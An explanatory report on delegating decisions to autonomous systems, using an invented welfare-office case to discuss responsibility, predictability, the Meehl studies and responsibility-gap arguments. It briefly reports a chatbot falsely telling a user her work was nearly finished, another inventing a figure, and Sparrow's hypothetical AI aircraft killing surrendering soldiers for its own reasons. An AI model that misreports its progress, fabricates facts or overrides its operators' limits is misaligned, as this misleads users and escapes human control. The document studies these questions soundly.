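# Delegating decisions to autonomous systems: predictability, displaced responsibility and human agency

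## What it means to delegate a decision, and what responsibility requires

People delegate a decision when they have the authority to make it but let another person or a machine make it instead. Ministers delegate to officials and patients to doctors, and the practice has always raised questions about who is responsible for a bad result. Delegating to machines is newer. Banks use software to refuse loans, welfare agencies use it to end benefits, carmakers build vehicles that brake on their own, and armed forces field weapons that select targets. Often nobody reviews the individual case before the machine acts. Philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and psychologists have studied how delegating to machines affects responsibility and people's capacity to act, and they have reached different conclusions.

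An invented case helps to keep the terms apart. A welfare office pays a monthly benefit to 40,000 people, and its director has bought a system from a software vendor to find those who no longer qualify. The system compares each file with payroll reports and past cases, estimates how likely the person is to still qualify, and schedules a stop to the payment if the estimate falls below a threshold the director chose. A clerk can override any of the listed stops between eight o'clock and noon, after which the rest take effect. One morning the list holds 200 names, including a woman whose employer has just paid her three months of back wages at once. The system has treated the lump sum as a rise in her monthly income. The clerk leaves the stop in place, and she loses a benefit she is still entitled to and cannot pay her rent.

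### Tasks, decisions and two meanings of autonomy

The director could have delegated only a task. If the software just added up reported wages and printed the total beside each name, a person would still decide whether to stop the payment. In the invented office, the payment stops unless somebody objects, so the system decides by default and the director has delegated a decision. The clerk's power to override the system does not change this by itself. It matters only if she can use it, and with 200 files to review in four hours, she has 72 seconds for each.

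An office can go from delegating a task to delegating a decision without anyone choosing to. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, in force since 2018, requires job seekers to complete set activities in return for income support, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* explains. Officials originally had to cut or cancel the payments of people who persistently failed to comply. According to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, a 2022 change in the law gave human decision-makers more discretion, but nobody updated the system to match. Wong and Mitchell's *Shadows of robodebt as welfare unlawfully cancelled* reports that the system terminated the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. Software that had been carrying out a mandatory rule was now making a decision that the law had given to a person.

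*AI agents*, programs that carry out multi-step jobs on a user's behalf, further blur the line between delegating a task and delegating a decision. Because they interpret vague instructions, they have more discretion than software with a fixed workflow, and a user who thinks she has handed over an errand may have handed over a series of small decisions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) describes delegation to them as a transfer of the authority to execute tasks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation more broadly, so that responsibility and accountability pass along with the authority. Authority can clearly pass to a machine, as when a system stops someone's payments, but whether any responsibility passes with it is disputed. The definition of "delegation" should therefore cover only the transfer of authority.

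The word "autonomy" causes similar trouble. In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, Kropp and Renner (2026) explain that engineers use "automation" for the predefined execution of a task and "autonomy" for a system's ability to reach goals under uncertain conditions without human intervention. A program that stops every payment above a fixed wage limit is automation. The vendor's system comes closer to autonomy in the engineers' sense because it has to assess files that nobody foresaw. For philosophers, autonomy is self-governance, the capacity to act on one's own reasons or values, and nothing in the case suggests that the system has it. The director wanted to trim the rolls, and she picked the threshold.

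SAE International, the engineering body whose levels of driving automation the car industry uses, considers the word "autonomous" too ambiguous to use. Its *J3016* (2021) rejects the word partly because even the most advanced driving systems run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. This report keeps the word because it is so well established elsewhere. We use *autonomous system* to mean a machine that selects and carries out actions under uncertain conditions without step-by-step human instruction, without implying that the machine governs itself.

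### Five kinds of responsibility

The question "Who was responsible for the wrongful stop?" has at least five meanings, and each can have a different answer. Four come from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, whose distinctions *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts to incidents involving AI. A fifth is accountability, as scholars of public administration use the term.

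| Kind | What it means | Who might bear it in the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Having contributed to the outcome | The vendor, the director, the clerk, the system, even the employer's payroll report |
| Role responsibility | Having tasks or duties that come with a position | The clerk (check the list), the director (staff the check), the vendor (test the product) |
| Legal liability | Being open to punishment or to a claim for compensation | The office or the vendor, possibly the clerk |
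| Moral responsibility | Being a fitting target of blame or praise | Any of the people involved, and perhaps the office or the vendor as an institution |
| Accountability | Having to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences | The clerk to the director, the director to a court or an ombudsman |

Causal responsibility is the easiest to come by. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory: something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The clerk's inaction passes, and so does an accurate payroll report that nobody could object to. Being a cause is therefore a long way from being to blame, although Porter and colleagues hold that blame requires it. They make causation a condition of legal liability as well. *What's my role?* (2024), which draws on their framework, complicates this by noting that a person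 can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution. The two statements fit together once one asks whose causing matters. When an employer pays for an employee's negligence, the employee caused the harm, and the law sends the bill to someone else. (Porter and colleagues leave out public law, the law that governs public bodies. A wronged claimant might well start there, by asking for a review of the decision.)

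Checking the list was the clerk's job, but that is a weaker basis for blame if the job was badly designed. Porter and colleagues ask whether a duty is clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. A clerk with 72 seconds per file may not be able to perform her duty. If the director also rates her on how fast she clears the list, her duty to check the files conflicts with her duty to work quickly.

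Accountability is a relation between people. On the definition that Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), gives, an actor has an obligation to explain and justify conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a superior; the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing the system's error rate on a website would be transparency, which Bovens thinks useful but insufficient, because no particular forum need examine it. (Philosophers also speak of "moral accountability" when they mean deserving resentment or blame, which is a different thing.)

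A person can have either accountability or moral responsibility without the other. A director who took up her post yesterday may have to explain the wrongful stop to a parliamentary committee although she had no part in it. A programmer at the vendor who knew about the back-pay error and kept quiet may deserve blame but never have to answer to a forum.

Even an honest answer may be worth little if the person giving it does not understand the tool they relied on. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, imagine a public employee who ranks job applicants with a rating tool. She is poorly trained and does not know that the tool is unsuited to the post. She can state her reasons truthfully, but nobody should accept them. The welfare clerk is in much the same position if she can tell the claimant only that the system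 flagged the claimant's file and is usually right. Someone at the vendor could explain more, but may have no obligation to.

### Control and knowledge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold that a person is morally responsible for an action if and only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about it. Both conditions are harder to apply than they sound.

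One common account defines control as the ability to have done otherwise. The clerk seems to meet this standard easily, since she had an override button on her screen. But the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that responsibility does not require this ability. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* retells, Jones does something for his own reasons while Black stands by, ready to make him do it if he wavers. Black never has to step in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics dispute whether the example rules out every alternative. Philosophers who find it persuasive look at how the action came about. The most influential of them, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, require "guidance control", meaning that the action must come from a process that is the agent's own and that responds to reasons.

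The two accounts can diverge sharply in the case of the welfare clerk. Suppose she has stopped reading the files and approves every stop. She could have overridden this one, but no reason in the file, however good, would have moved her, so her routine that morning was not responsive to the reasons that mattered. Whether this excuses her probably depends on how she came to work that way and whether her workload left her an alternative.

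The knowledge condition has more parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia's illustration is a man named John who presses a wall button at a gym and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing; she falls and breaks an arm. To blame him directly, one might require that he was aware of four things:

- what he was doing, under the right description (starting the treadmill with Mary on it, as opposed to switching on a light);
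- what made it wrong;
- what might follow from it;
- that he had an acceptable alternative.

Philosophers dispute every item on this list. Some think it is enough that the consequences were reasonably foreseeable, and some deny that awareness of alternatives matters. They also disagree about what awareness involves. If the clerk learned about the back-pay problem last spring but did not think of it that morning, philosophers who require a conscious thought at the time would excuse her, at least provisionally, while those who count stored knowledge as awareness would not.

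Ignorance does not always excuse, either. If John threw away the instruction booklet unread, or the clerk skipped the training session, most philosophers would trace the blame back to that earlier failure. Michael Zimmerman asked whether the clerk knew that skipping the training was wrong when she skipped it. If she did not, that ignorance has to be traced back as well, and we may never find a moment when she knowingly did wrong. If the argument is right, much everyday blame may be unjustified, whether or not computers are involved. The case is simpler if the clerk was never offered any training, and the question then is whether the director is to blame.

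Delegation affects both conditions. Loi and Spielkamp describe an ideal form of delegation in which every step handed to the machine serves the person's goal as she intended. She then controls the machine indirectly and remains fully responsible for what it does. They think this seldom happens, because responsibility may be spread through an organisation, someone else may have set the machine's goals, or the user may not understand how it works. The invented office has all of these problems to some degree. The clerk who had the claimant's file had little idea how the system had processed it, and the vendor's programmers, who understood the system, never saw the file. If nobody meets both conditions, the claimant may have suffered a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame but no one qualifies. This is called a *responsibility gap*, and philosophers dispute whether such gaps are real.

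### Agency, and the feeling of it

*Human agency* is a person's capacity to act for reasons and to "make a difference" to what happens. The quoted phrase comes from the sociologist Anthony Giddens, whom Kropp and Renner quote. The *sense of agency* is the feeling of having brought an outcome about, and it can be mistaken. The clerk may feel that she did nothing to the claimant, even though leaving the stop in place was one cause of the outcome. Or she might feel in charge because she has an override button, even if the system reinstates every stop she cancels.

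People casually attribute agency to machines when they say that the computer decided, and some philosophers do so deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) reports that Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders would count certain programs as moral agents, able to bear a kind of accountability without responsibility. It also reports Deborah Johnson's objection that this draws attention away from the people who build and deploy them. Porter and colleagues take the majority view that AI systems are not moral agents, on the ground that they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. If that is right, the clerk and the system escape blame for different reasons. The clerk may have an *excuse* for this one act, but others can still demand better of her. The system would be *exempt*, as a small child is, because it makes no sense to demand better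 of it.

None of this shows that people lose agency overall when an office automates. In work from 2002, summarised in the same encyclopedia entry, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis found that computerised public agencies had moved decisions from "street-level" officials, who meet the public, to "system-level" ones, the managers and computer experts who turn law into code. The clerk may have lost discretion that the director and the vendor gained. The claimant, however, now has to persuade somebody who may lack the power to help her.

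### The questions and the evidence

The case raises three questions. Why would an office give such a decision to a machine? When the decision turns out badly, where does responsibility go, and is it *displaced*, meaning moved in feeling, judgement or practice from the people who shaped the decision to a machine or another person? Do autonomous systems remove human agency, only appear to remove it, or rearrange it?

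Researchers in science and technology studies and feminist theory, as well as philosophers, have worked on these questions. *Science and technology studies* (STS) is the social study of how people make and use science and technology. Its researchers observe machines in laboratories, offices and homes, and many treat agency as arising in the relations between people and machines. *Feminist theory* studies how gender, and the inequalities tied to it, shape knowledge, work and power. Feminist writers on technology ask whose labour keeps an "autonomous" machine running, and whose idea of an independent person its makers had in mind.

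Studies of responsibility use different kinds of evidence. Philosophers can establish by argument that a clerk who lacked control deserves no blame, but not how many clerks lack it. Fieldworkers can watch what a clerk does with her 72 seconds, though only in the few offices that let them in. Experimenters can randomly assign people to decide alone or through a machine, then measure how responsible they feel and whom others blame, usually with small stakes and strangers. Accident reports, court judgments and the records of welfare agencies and armed forces show who had to answer, pay or resign, but only for failures that somebody noticed and investigated.

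## Why people and organisations hand decisions to machines

The director of the invented welfare office could have hired more clerks. She bought software instead, and her reasons may have been good ones. Clerks draw salaries and get tired, and two of them may treat identical files differently. Kropp and Renner list the benefits that automation promises: lower costs, higher productivity, less mental effort, closer monitoring and greater precision. Some decisions are also painful to make, and a person may be glad to get rid of them. (The philosopher John Danaher makes a version of this argument about tragic choices, in which every option wrongs someone, and experimenters have studied people who delegate to avoid blame.)

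### Rules before computers

Most of these attractions are older than computers. In *Economy and Society*, the German sociologist Max Weber likened a developed bureaucracy to a machine and other ways of running an office to handwork. Trained officials who follow written rules are faster and more precise than local notables who govern in their spare time, and often cheaper. Weber considered calculable rules the most important feature of modern bureaucracy because a modern economy depends on predictable results. For example, a trader who knows the customs rules can work out in advance what the customs office will charge him.

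Officials in such an office decide "without regard for persons", which protects claimants who have no friends there, though it sounds cold. Weber connected this with equality before the law and guarantees against arbitrary treatment. He also recognised that bureaucracy makes it harder to handle each case in the way that suits it best, and that people without property may want help more than formal equality. Lawyers of his day angrily rejected the picture of a judge as an automaton that takes in documents and fees at the top and delivers a verdict at the bottom. Weber suspected that they were angry because a consistently bureaucratic court would come close to that picture.

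Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, describe this as an ideal type, or model, published in 1921–22, after Weber's death. The welfare software fits the model in its speed and its indifference to persons, but it may not meet Weber's condition that every bureaucratic act rest on reasons open to rational debate. A claimant can dispute a rule that ends benefits above a certain wage, or dispute that she earned that wage. If the software has only estimated a 31 percent chance that she still qualifies, it is much less clear what she should dispute.

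The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* that officials adopt rules when outsiders do not trust their judgement. His main example is the American state engineers who planned canals and dams. They had firm professional views about which waterways suited which projects, and they settled the rest by political negotiation. When the New Deal of the 1930s greatly expanded this work, critics and competitors attacked their planning, and the engineers replied that their planning was all a matter of calculating costs and benefits. Opponents then held them to that standard in hearings and lawsuits, so the engineers had to turn makeshift calculations into formal procedures. They did so because they needed something they could defend in public, not because they had come to believe that calculation was better than their own judgement.

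A welfare director who has to face a parliamentary committee is under similar pressure, because it is easier to say that everyone faced the same test than that a clerk had a bad feeling about a file. The test may only appear impartial, since somebody chose it and its threshold. But Porter warns against idealising personal judgement. In *The Greatest Number*, an interview with Adam Florin, he imagines a welfare system in which a few officials award benefits according to their own sense of who needs them. They may respond to the suffering of people close to them, and claimants who seem different will do badly, even if no official means any harm. He thinks rules can still leave room for professional discretion.

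### Formulas against experts

Rules have a good record on accuracy, though officials may adopt them for unrelated reasons. The American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining the same information about a person to make a prediction. In the *clinical* method, an expert judges the case, perhaps after discussing it with colleagues. In the *mechanical* method, the prediction comes from a formula or table. Meehl's 1954 book covered about 20 studies, and in all of them the formula was at least as accurate as the expert.

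By 1996, researchers had run 136 studies comparing clinical judgement with mechanical prediction by formula. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the mechanical method almost always equalled or beat the clinical one. In a preface of the same year, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that no more than 5 percent of the studies favoured the clinician. The average advantage was modest, however. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, put it at about 10 percent, and found that the formula did substantially better in only 33 to 47 percent of studies, depending on the analysis. Even when the two methods are equally accurate, there is reason to prefer the formula, because it costs almost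 nothing per case and gives the same answer every time.

These studies compared predictions with outcomes that researchers could check, so they are less helpful where people disagree about the right decision. A formula also uses only the information that somebody thought to include. Meehl's example was a man who goes to the cinema every week but has just broken his leg. An observer who knows about the leg should overrule a formula that predicts he will go this week. The claimant's back pay is the same kind of exception, and anyone who glanced at her payslip would have seen it. But experts who are free to overrule a formula may find exceptions too often, and then they lose the advantage of using the formula.

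The roboticist Ronald Arkin has extended the comparison to war. Soldiers break the laws of war out of fear, anger or a desire for revenge, and they may shoot too early because they want to survive. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers could make it hold fire until it had identified a target. Arkin argues that such robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though he does not claim they would be perfect. Meehl's findings give this argument only limited support, because psychologists can test a formula for predicting relapse on thousands of past patients whose outcomes are known. A similar record of right and wrong decisions to shoot would be far harder to assemble, and enemies have good reason to make lawful targets hard to tell from unlawful ones.

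Even a mediocre rule has an advantage over intuition because people can examine it. Williamson (2021), in *AI as Mediator*, imagines resolving to take an umbrella whenever a weather site puts the chance of rain above 30 percent. He can then count how often he gets soaked or carries the umbrella needlessly, and adjust the threshold. If he just decided each morning, he would have nothing to evaluate. Similarly, the welfare director cannot rerun a clerk's hunches, but she can rerun last year's files at several thresholds and compare the wrongful stops, provided somebody has established which stops were wrongful.

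Williamson can read the 30 percent threshold in his rule without knowing why today's forecast is 25. The director is in the same position if her vendor's estimates come from a model too complicated for anyone to read. She can still experiment on the model, for instance by changing one entry in a file and seeing whether the estimate changes. This is less useful than being able to read the rule, but it is more than she could do with a clerk.

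### Four meanings of "predictable"

Much of the case for delegation rests on the claim that machines are predictable. "Predictable" has at least four meanings, and a system can be predictable in one sense but not in the others.

*Repeatability* means that the same input always produces the same output. A fixed formula is repeatable in a way that a tired clerk is not. Repeatable output can still be wrong, since software that mistakes back pay for a pay rise will do so every time. Software can also give different outputs for the same input, for example after a vendor updates the model, or when a program picks its output partly at random, as chatbots usually do.

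*Aggregate predictability* means knowing how often a system will err over many decisions. A director who knows the error rate can budget for appeals and compensation. But the rate holds only while new cases resemble those used to measure it. A change in how employers report wages, for example, could suddenly double it.

*Case predictability* means knowing what the system will do in a particular case. Weber's trader had it because he could read the rule. The claimant would have liked to know, before her employer paid her, that receiving three months' wages at once would end her benefit. Even if a complicated model always gives the same output for the same input, she may have no way to find out its decision beforehand.

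Finally, people may hope that a predictive system will give them *control over the future*, but prediction does not guarantee control. Nowotny's *In AI We Trust* (2021) points out that experts had long expected further pandemics, although they could not say when or where. Governments were still unprepared for COVID-19.

An organisation can predict how many errors it will make without knowing which decisions will be wrong. Suppose the office makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 1 percent wrong. The expected number of errors is 100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 31, so the total will be between roughly 940 and 1,060 in 19 years out of 20. The director can know this range in January, but she can't identify the people affected in time to correct their files.

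Assuming that errors are independent is generous, because one fault in how software reads back pay affects everyone who receives it. If a large employer settles a wage dispute in March, hundreds of errors may occur together, and the total for the year may be far from 1,000.

The average also conceals who bears the errors. They might fall like this:

| Claimants | Decisions | Error rate | Expected errors |
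|---|---|---|---|
| Steady wages | 90,000 | 0.2% | 180 |
| Irregular wages | 10,000 | 8.2% | 820 |
| All | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 |

The overall error rate is still 1 percent, but people with irregular wages are 41 times as likely as others to suffer an error. If the director breaks the figures down by wage type, she still cannot identify the wrong files, but she knows which group to check. If she sent the irregular-wage files, a tenth of the total, to her clerks, they would review the files containing 82 percent of the expected errors.

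A system with a 1 percent error rate can be wrong in a much larger share of the cases where it stops someone's benefit. Suppose it makes 100,000 decisions, 1,000 of them wrong. If 2,000 of the decisions stop a payment, and half of the errors are wrongful stops, then 500 of the 2,000 stops are wrong, or one in four.

Meehl defended applying aggregate probabilities to individual cases, and according to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), nobody has significantly improved on his analysis since 1954. Even a patient who will have only one operation, for example, should prefer the surgeon with the lower death rate, other things being equal. By the same reasoning, the director should prefer the method that errs less often. This justifies the director's choice of method, but it does not explain to the claimant why her payment stopped or give anyone a reason to leave the mistake uncorrected.

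### Capable agents and self-fulfilling predictions

The more a machine can do without instructions, the harder it may be to foresee what it will do. *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2006), by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, discusses the old dream of software that acts as a person's proxy, travelling while the person stays in place. Kropp and Renner quote Suchman on the employer's dilemma that such agents become less reliable as they become more "empowered" and better able to pursue their own interests instead of the employer's.

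Human agents also become more useful but less predictable when they are given more discretion. A travel agent who can book only the flight his customer names is safe but not very useful. If he may also change the route or the destination when an airport closes, she no longer has to plan for every difficulty, but she cannot be sure where she will end up. Software can create the same dilemma without having interests of its own if its target differs from the user's, as when a booking program favours hotels that pay its maker a commission.

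The dilemma does not always hold. A more capable system may achieve the user's goal more often even as its individual steps become harder to foresee, so that aggregate predictability improves while case predictability gets worse. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage a single bad step can do. A customer booking a hotel can probably tolerate an odd choice, but an army selecting targets cannot.

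In *On our power to fulfil the prophecies of predictive algorithms*, Nowotny, who comes from science and technology studies, says that organisations turn to predictive algorithms for efficiency, lower costs and less "noise", Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein's term for unwanted variation in human judgement. People use these systems to gain control over an uncertain future. But a prediction changes how people behave, and if they adapt to it they may make it come true. They then have less influence over the future than before. Nowotny thinks people are especially prone to this because the algorithms make predictions about individuals, while older statistics described groups. A patient who hears her own risk of a disease easily forgets that it is only a probability.

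King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, define a self-fulfilling prophecy as, roughly, a prediction that makes itself true, and they argue that automation makes the problems with such predictions worse. If a bank's software rates a borrower as risky, the bank may charge her more interest, and the higher payments may push her into default. The bank's records would then show a correct prediction, and the vendor may train the next version of the software on it.

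If a bank refuses a woman a loan because it predicts she will default, nobody learns whether she would have repaid it. *The Prediction Society*, a law article, treats this loss of the chance to test a prediction as separate from another problem, that people cannot prove a prediction about them false before the event. Both problems undermine aggregate predictability, because the bank's own decisions may have distorted the error rate it measures.

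A prediction can fulfil itself when it is about people and they, or someone with power over them, act on it. Taking an umbrella, as in Williamson's example, does not change the weather. Nowotny's argument is therefore stronger for credit and welfare than for prediction in general, and it does not establish how often such predictions fulfil themselves.

### Are people any better?

Defenders of delegation can reply that people have the same faults, which is a good answer to anyone who compares real software with an ideal official. Clerks decide similar cases differently. An official may not know why she distrusted a file, and the reasons she writes down may have occurred to her afterwards. If the choice is between an opaque model and an opaque person who errs more often, opacity is no reason to choose the person.

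Comparing error rates leaves out the number of decisions, however. Suppose the clerks used to review 10,000 files a year and got 3 percent wrong, which makes 300 errors. Software makes it cheap to review all 100,000, and at 1 percent it produces 1,000. The error rate has fallen by two-thirds, and more than three times as many people have suffered an error. (The office may also have caught many more overpayments. Whether that makes up for it is a question about values, which an accuracy study cannot settle.)

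Human inconsistency can also help people. A claimant who meets an unreasonable clerk may meet a reasonable one later, and an applicant turned down by one bank can try another. If every bank uses the same software, the applicant will meet the same mistake everywhere. A claimant can also show a clerk a payslip and explain it. The clerk can take it into account even if nobody planned for it, and a superior can ask the clerk to justify that decision, whereas software can use the payslip only if somebody has provided a way to enter it.

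Often, organisations use a person and a machine together, as the invented office does. Meehl's studies compared experts with formulas. They did not test a clerk who has 72 seconds per file and works with a machine, so their results do not show how well that combination will do.

### What users say about their reasons

People who use AI in their own lives have less need to justify it than organisations, whose stated reasons for buying software may be the ones that sound best to a committee. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore who used AI chatbots every day. Between April and July 2025, the researchers collected video diaries, interviewed participants for about two hours each at home or at work, and spoke to 12 of them again later. Google funded the study, and several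 of the researchers work there.

Participants most often reported feeling better able to shape their lives. They described gains in getting things done, thinking clearly, handling emotions and dealing with other people. Fewer described gains in dealing with institutions, although one parent in Singapore, who had known nothing about support services for an autistic son, now felt able to test the clinicians' expertise. A woman who worked in budgeting had time for two-hour lunches with her colleagues.

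Serious errors mostly did not put these users off, which suggests that reliability was not their main reason for delegating. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot, which she credited with helping her to escape a religious cult. A medical student discovered that a chatbot had made up a key figure while giving him investment advice. He laughed it off, saying that he had never trusted it. Beacock and colleagues conclude that users weigh the likely consequences of errors against the agency they feel they gain, and do not insist on reliability first.

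People with the least stable lives reported the largest gains in agency and used chatbots for the most sensitive matters. Lila, who doubted her own abilities, repeatedly revised the same emails with a chatbot and then berated herself for wasting time. Isaac, who already felt in control of his life, used AI only to look things up and reported no gain in agency.

The finding about errors is weaker because all the participants were daily users, which excluded anyone who had given up after a bad experience. Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is not representative and that their method cannot establish causes with certainty. They also collected their data before AI agents were in wide use. Much of what participants described was getting advice or help with a task, rather than delegating a decision.

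People can also feel more capable without becoming so. Beacock and colleagues use "perceived agency" to mean a general feeling of capacity, which is broader than the sense of having caused a particular outcome. They warn that this feeling may bring no material benefit, or may accompany a loss of skill. Travis, who used AI to analyse data at work, had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum. Participants generally did not feel better able to influence government, the labour market or technology itself.

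Interviews like these are good evidence of what people value in a tool and how they explain their use of it, but not of motives they haven't noticed or would rather not admit. Someone who delegates a decision to escape blame is unlikely to say so. The people interviewed also chose the tool and mostly live with the results themselves. In the welfare office, by contrast, the director chose the software and the claimant lost her rent money, so asking the director whether she feels more capable would reveal little about how the software affected the claimant's agency.

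## Philosophical arguments about who is responsible

If the claimant in the invented welfare office asks who is to blame for the stop, she may hear that too many people worked on the system for any one of them to be responsible, that all software has bugs, that the computer made the decision, or that the vendor's contract rules out liability. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described these four barriers to accountability in 1996, when most software still followed rules programmers had written by hand.

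*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reviews Nissenbaum's argument and explains that each barrier hides something different. Nissenbaum took from the philosopher Joel Feinberg the idea that people are to blame for a harm if their faulty actions caused it. When *many hands* contribute, it is hard to see who caused the harm. Calling an error a *bug* makes it look like bad luck when it may have been somebody's faulty work. *Blaming the computer* shifts blame from people who can answer for the harm to a machine that cannot. With *ownership without liability*, the company may plainly be at fault, but its licence terms let it keep the rights of an owner and refuse the obligations.

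The Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. The researchers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any single person, though several people could have acted differently. Nissenbaum thought that everyone connected to such a harm should answer for their part. Legal liability, by contrast, is about finding somebody to pay, and once one party has been found, the others may escape.

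She expected that often nobody would come forward, sometimes because people were puzzled about who was at fault and sometimes because they wanted to avoid blame. Later philosophers have developed both possibilities. Some argue that nobody is responsible for what certain machines do, while others argue that somebody usually is responsible but is avoiding blame.

### Matthias on machines that learn

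The programmer and philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody is responsible for some of what learning machines do. He began with ordinary machines. An operating manual describes what a device will do, and so transfers control over it from the manufacturer to the user. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If a man burns his house down with a candle that behaved normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

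Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning after delivery. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, which means that it cannot improve without sometimes getting things wrong, and the manufacturer could not have predicted this particular error. In outline, the argument runs:

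1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over its behaviour.
2. Some machines change the rules they act on while in use, and nobody has enough control over what they then do.
3. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm that these machines cause.

Matthias adds that people will not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work and human supervision is often impossible or too expensive. He therefore expects the gap to widen.

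Matthias argues that the manufacturer's ability to predict the lift's behaviour statistically does not settle who is responsible for a particular error, since even if 97 percent of lifts run within 1 percent of their best performance, this guarantees nothing about that error. He is right that statistics about many lifts do not make individual errors predictable. It is much less clear whether responsibility requires individual errors to be predictable, and much of the later dispute depends on this question.

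The welfare office fits Matthias's argument less well than one might expect. Matthias holds that programmers remain responsible for a program they wrote line by line, since they can inspect and correct it. If the vendor wrote a rule that treats any rise in monthly pay as a lasting rise in income, the claimant's loss results from a programming mistake. The vendor might instead have trained a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted during training, and kept those numbers unchanged from delivery onward. Nobody could find the mistake by reading the numbers, but a tester who entered one file with three months' back pay would probably have found it.

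The argument is strongest if the system keeps learning from whether the clerk overrides it. Suppose it handled back pay correctly when the office bought it. The clerk, with 72 seconds per file, lets nearly every stop stand, and the system counts each one as confirmed. After a year it stops payments it would once have continued. The vendor sold a working product, and the clerk never knew she was training it. Still, the director could have asked what a system would learn from a clerk who had no time to object, so even here the error was not obviously beyond everyone's control.

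### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about war and drew a stronger conclusion. He imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The AI identifies the soldiers correctly but bombs them for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

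1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if typically nobody is responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers of a fully autonomous weapon are not responsible for what it decides to do.
3. The officer who sends it into battle is not responsible either, because she does not control its decisions.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. Therefore, it is wrong to fight with such weapons.

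Sparrow defends the first premise by appealing to respect. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility for the decision treats them like vermin, and that their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. He allows for accidents, which happen in every war. The other premises depend on the weapon being independent enough for its makers and its commander to disown what it does, but too unlike a person to take the blame. Sparrow grants, in a passage quoted in Danaher's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017), that we could insist on blaming the officer, but we would then sometimes hold her entirely responsible for things she had no control over. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

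Sparrow means much more by "autonomous" than engineers do. He requires that the weapon's actions come from its own ends, and he thinks existing "fire and forget" weapons raise no new problem. The welfare system has no ends of its own, so his reasons for excusing designers and commanders do not excuse the vendor or the director. But a version of his first premise still applies. The state should not take away someone's income unless some person can answer for the decision. This requires only accountability, which is less than Sparrow demands, but the claimant could reasonably insist on it.

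Sparrow thinks that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while. He expects faster battles to push armies into dropping the requirement because people would have less time to review each attack, just as the clerk has less time to check a growing list.

### Ways to close the gap

Perhaps the people who built or deployed the machine are responsible because they knew it would sometimes fail and went ahead anyway. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he could control how much he drank. Similarly, the director chose to run a fallible system on 40,000 people's income. Schulzke makes a related argument in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, that responsibility for a weapon's actions is spread across the chain of command.

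But taking a risk is not always wrong. Suppose the director tested the system thoroughly, gave her clerks enough time, and ended up with fewer errors than clerks alone would have made. She has done all that anyone could ask, and the claimant still cannot pay her rent. If nobody in the chain was careless, dividing responsibility among them does not make any of them guilty. The reply therefore works against careless deployers, who may well be the majority, but leaves a responsibility gap where everyone took care. One can then ask why that gap should worry us more than other accidents do. Matthias accepts that nobody is to blame when a technician loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, and that society bears the cost. He worries about how common such cases will become.

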